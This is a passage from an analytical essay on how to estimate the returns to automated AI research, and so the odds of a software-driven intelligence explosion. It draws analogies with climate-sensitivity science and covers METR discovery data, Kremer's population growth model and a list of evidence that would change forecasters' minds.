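Shared errors can also cancel, as an error about aerosols partly did in the climate synthesis. For example, Ho and colleagues estimate that software efficiency grows fourfold or 20-fold a year, depending on which Llama models they use to value extra compute. The larger estimate makes r 2.2 times as large but makes capability respond 40% less to efficiency, so f is only 1.3 times as large. Errors cancel like this only if both links use the same data. Cunningham and colleagues took efficiency growth from a study of prediction error and the response of capability from the Epoch index, so a mistake in one need not offset a mistake in the other.

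### The likelihood of a faster pace

To include an observation in a synthesis, researchers must work out how probable it would be at each possible value of r. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled shows how hard this is.

Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year, and AI then suddenly raises research effort to twice its previous trend and keeps it there. In the standard model, with no duplicated work, the pace of software progress doubles at once and then slows as the easy improvements run out. Six months later, it is 1.3 times the old pace if r is 0.7 and 1.5 times if r is 1.4. METR's margin of error is so wide that a measurement of 1.5 would be less than 10% more probable under the higher r, so it would hardly change anyone's estimate of r.

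Nobody knows how much research effort rose, either. If it had tripled, an r of 0.7 would give 1.4 times the old pace after six months, almost the same as if effort had doubled and r were 1.4. Uncertainty about how much useful research AI contributes therefore makes r hard to estimate, just as uncertainty about aerosols made climate sensitivity hard to estimate from the thermometer record.

### In search of an ice age

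Ancient climates helped get around the aerosol problem because they involved large changes with roughly known outcomes. An equivalent for AI would be a past episode in which research labour suddenly became abundant or a technology fed back into its own development.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) writes that how much AI speeds up a field depends on three features, which are the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Another field is a good guide to AI research only to the extent that the two are similar in all three.

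AI labour has recently become abundant in several fields. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares public records of discovery before and after the start of 2026.

| Public record | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL (encryption software) | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws reported in cURL (a data transfer tool) | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
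| Security flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Software gains in the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No acceleration |

These counts overstate the value of the discoveries. In the first half of 2026, reported flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while flaws that attackers were known to be using rose only 10%.

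The records most similar to AI research are the ones that did not clearly accelerate. METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven optimisation problems it examined, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI made five contributions to the contest, but they accounted for a small share of the total gain. METR calls the lack of acceleration something of a puzzle, because a team had reported in January that it used a simple model and very little computation to improve on the best known results for all five problems it tried.

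The optimisation records would be evidence against a rapid takeoff if they were a reliable guide, but they end in August and leave out whatever AI companies keep secret. METR also did not know how much people had spent on AI in each field. Anthropic, for example, had offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws, and there is no sign of a comparable effort on chess programs. Having the records without the spending is like knowing how cold an ice age was but not how large the ice sheets were.

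Mathematics has changed even more. People had solved just under two problems a year from a well-known list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green. By August 2026, AI had solved one problem on the list and half of another that year, and it has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel treats this progress as a preview of AI research. It is good evidence of what abundant AI labour can achieve where thinking is almost the only input, so it is relevant to a takeoff in which experimental compute is not a bottleneck. But it cannot show whether compute is a bottleneck, and a count of solved problems does not measure diminishing returns.

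None of these fields completes the loop, because a safer browser or a new theorem does little to improve the next AI system. Economic history does contain a complete loop, in which better technology fed more people and more people had more ideas. As Ord summarises, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years, the growth rate of economies and populations was roughly proportional to the number of people. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates until it becomes infinite at a definite date.

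This is the closest equivalent to an ice age in the AI evidence, because the change is very large and the evidence doesn't depend on AI companies or their benchmarks. It shows that feedback from ideas to researchers can overcome diminishing returns for a very long time. It also shows that such acceleration can end before ideas run out. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed because richer families had fewer children, so better technology no longer produced more people.

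The comparison is still loose. Raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while a company can copy an AI system in minutes. Historians' figures for early populations are rough, and land, trade and institutions changed along with population. Kremer's result makes it harder to dismiss an accelerating loop as impossible, but it can't be used to distinguish an r of 0.8 for AI software from an r of 1.2.

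### Returns measured under other conditions

The pattern effect made estimates of climate sensitivity from the historical record too low. Estimates of r may have a similar flaw, because they come from a period when people did the research and compute kept growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas. In the usual one, capability is software efficiency multiplied by training compute. In their extreme case, where software progress needs growing compute, capability is compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. Suppose efficiency and compute have both tripled every year and are now equal. Capability has grown ninefold a year under both formulas, so past data cannot distinguish them. If compute then stops growing while efficiency continues to triple, capability triples every year under the usual formula and does not grow under the other.

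Climate scientists could estimate the pattern effect by running the same models with two patterns of warming, and had good reason to think that correcting for it would raise sensitivity. Even the direction of the correction for r is uncertain. Growing compute probably biased estimates of r upward, but Chan and colleagues note that most of them leave out improvements made after the main training, which would bias them downward. Researchers could run an experiment like the climate one on a small scale by giving some teams of AI agents a fixed compute budget and others a growing one, then comparing how quickly each kind of team ran out of improvements.

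The correction matters less if the growth equation itself is wrong. A synthesis would have to allow for that by averaging over rival equations, as Sherwood and Forest recommend for estimates of climate sensitivity. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the standard equation holds at very high growth rates, and expects no explosion if it doesn't. Tadepalli's interval implies about a 56% chance that r is above 1, so the forecaster's probability of an explosion is 28%. Learning r exactly would either lower that probability to zero or raise it to 50%, but no higher, because the forecaster would still be unsure of the equation.

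### Learning against the clock

Experiments would let AI researchers learn faster than climate scientists could. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an even quicker method, in which companies ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be subjective, but they would come within days and bear directly on σ, which has no reliable estimate.

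The signal would also grow quickly once AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the standard model, again with no duplicated work, progress speeds up if r is 1.2 and slows down if r is 0.8. The two growth rates differ by a factor of two once software is about five times as efficient. If efficiency started out doubling every four and a half months, as it has recently, this would take 9 to 13 months, compared with decades for telling similar climate sensitivities apart.

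If full automation immediately made software progress eight times as fast, which is Forethought's central assumption, the same fivefold improvement would take five to seven weeks. The evidence would arrive sooner, but the takeoff would also be faster, so people would have no more time to use it. Learning the answer takes the same amount of AI progress at any speed, whereas climate scientists could study the ice age without waiting for the planet to warm. For values closer to the threshold, such as 0.9 and 1.1, software would have to become about 30 times as efficient before the growth rates differed by a factor of two.

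Secrecy slows learning further by affecting both experiments and records. Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing frontier AI, so outsiders who tested it on such work would underestimate what the company's own staff can do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track figures such as how they divide compute between uses and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than staff. Governments could collect the commercially sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry-wide totals. These would help to estimate r but would hide a single company pulling ahead.

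People also respond to AI forecasts in ways that change what forecasters are trying to measure, whereas burning less coal doesn't change climate sensitivity. A company that believes AI can automate research will move compute and staff into automating it, which raises f. Public opposition works the other way, and Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled after local resistance in the first three months of 2026. If such opposition slowed the growth of compute, it would delay a takeoff and also create the conditions for one of the most informative tests of r.

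### Evidence that would change minds

That test is first on a list in *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a January 2026 post that sorts possible observations by how strongly they would support a takeoff driven by software alone. The grades below come from the post, and the timing follows from what each observation requires.

| Observation | Strength | How early it could come |
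|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit | Strong | Only once compute growth slows |
| A randomised trial shows that extra research labour brings compounding gains | Strong | Within months, if a company agrees |
| Universities or others with little compute keep making large contributions | Strong | Now |
| Methods from small experiments keep working in large training runs | Strong | Now, but the last tests need frontier-scale runs |
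| Companies with less compute keep up through talent | Medium | Now |
| AI makes programmers much faster | Weak | Already happening |

The third and fourth rows concern whether compute limits research, so they bear on σ more than on r. The last row is weak evidence because AI's judgement about what to research is likely to matter more than its coding once research is fully automated. The table omits evidence of faster progress inside a company, such as METR found at Anthropic, because it does not separate the effect of extra labour from that of extra experimental compute. Evidence on whether ideas will run out is weak before a takeoff, because today's pace of discovery is a poor guide to ideas that nobody has looked for.

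Another early test, of f, could use Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so a company could randomly assign the two models to its teams. A 15% difference would be hard to see in a single release, but it would compound over several. At 15% per point, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would have made research about nine times as productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. The test requires no guess about r after full automation, and it could show that f was approaching 1 before f reached it.

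Evidence that r is below 1 would be harder to obtain. The clearest sign would be progress slowing after AI has taken over the research on a fixed stock of chips. A commenter on the January post argued that even this would not settle the matter, because a takeoff might depend on some mental ability that people cannot expand but AI eventually could, such as learning from very few experiments. Low returns measured before AI had that ability would then show only that those systems were not capable enough to take off, just as the years without COVID-19 before 2020 gave no indication of how fast it would spread.

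The post's author replied that early AI researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, so low returns today should count as evidence against a takeoff. That seems right for the first stage, but the commenter's point still limits how much anyone can learn from the absence of a takeoff so far. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a takeoff will start at one of the next ten levels of AI ability, with each level equally likely. After three levels pass without one, her probability falls only to 41%.

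The post predicted some evidence within a year and "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030". That date may be up to three years after the AI Futures team expects a Superhuman AI Researcher.
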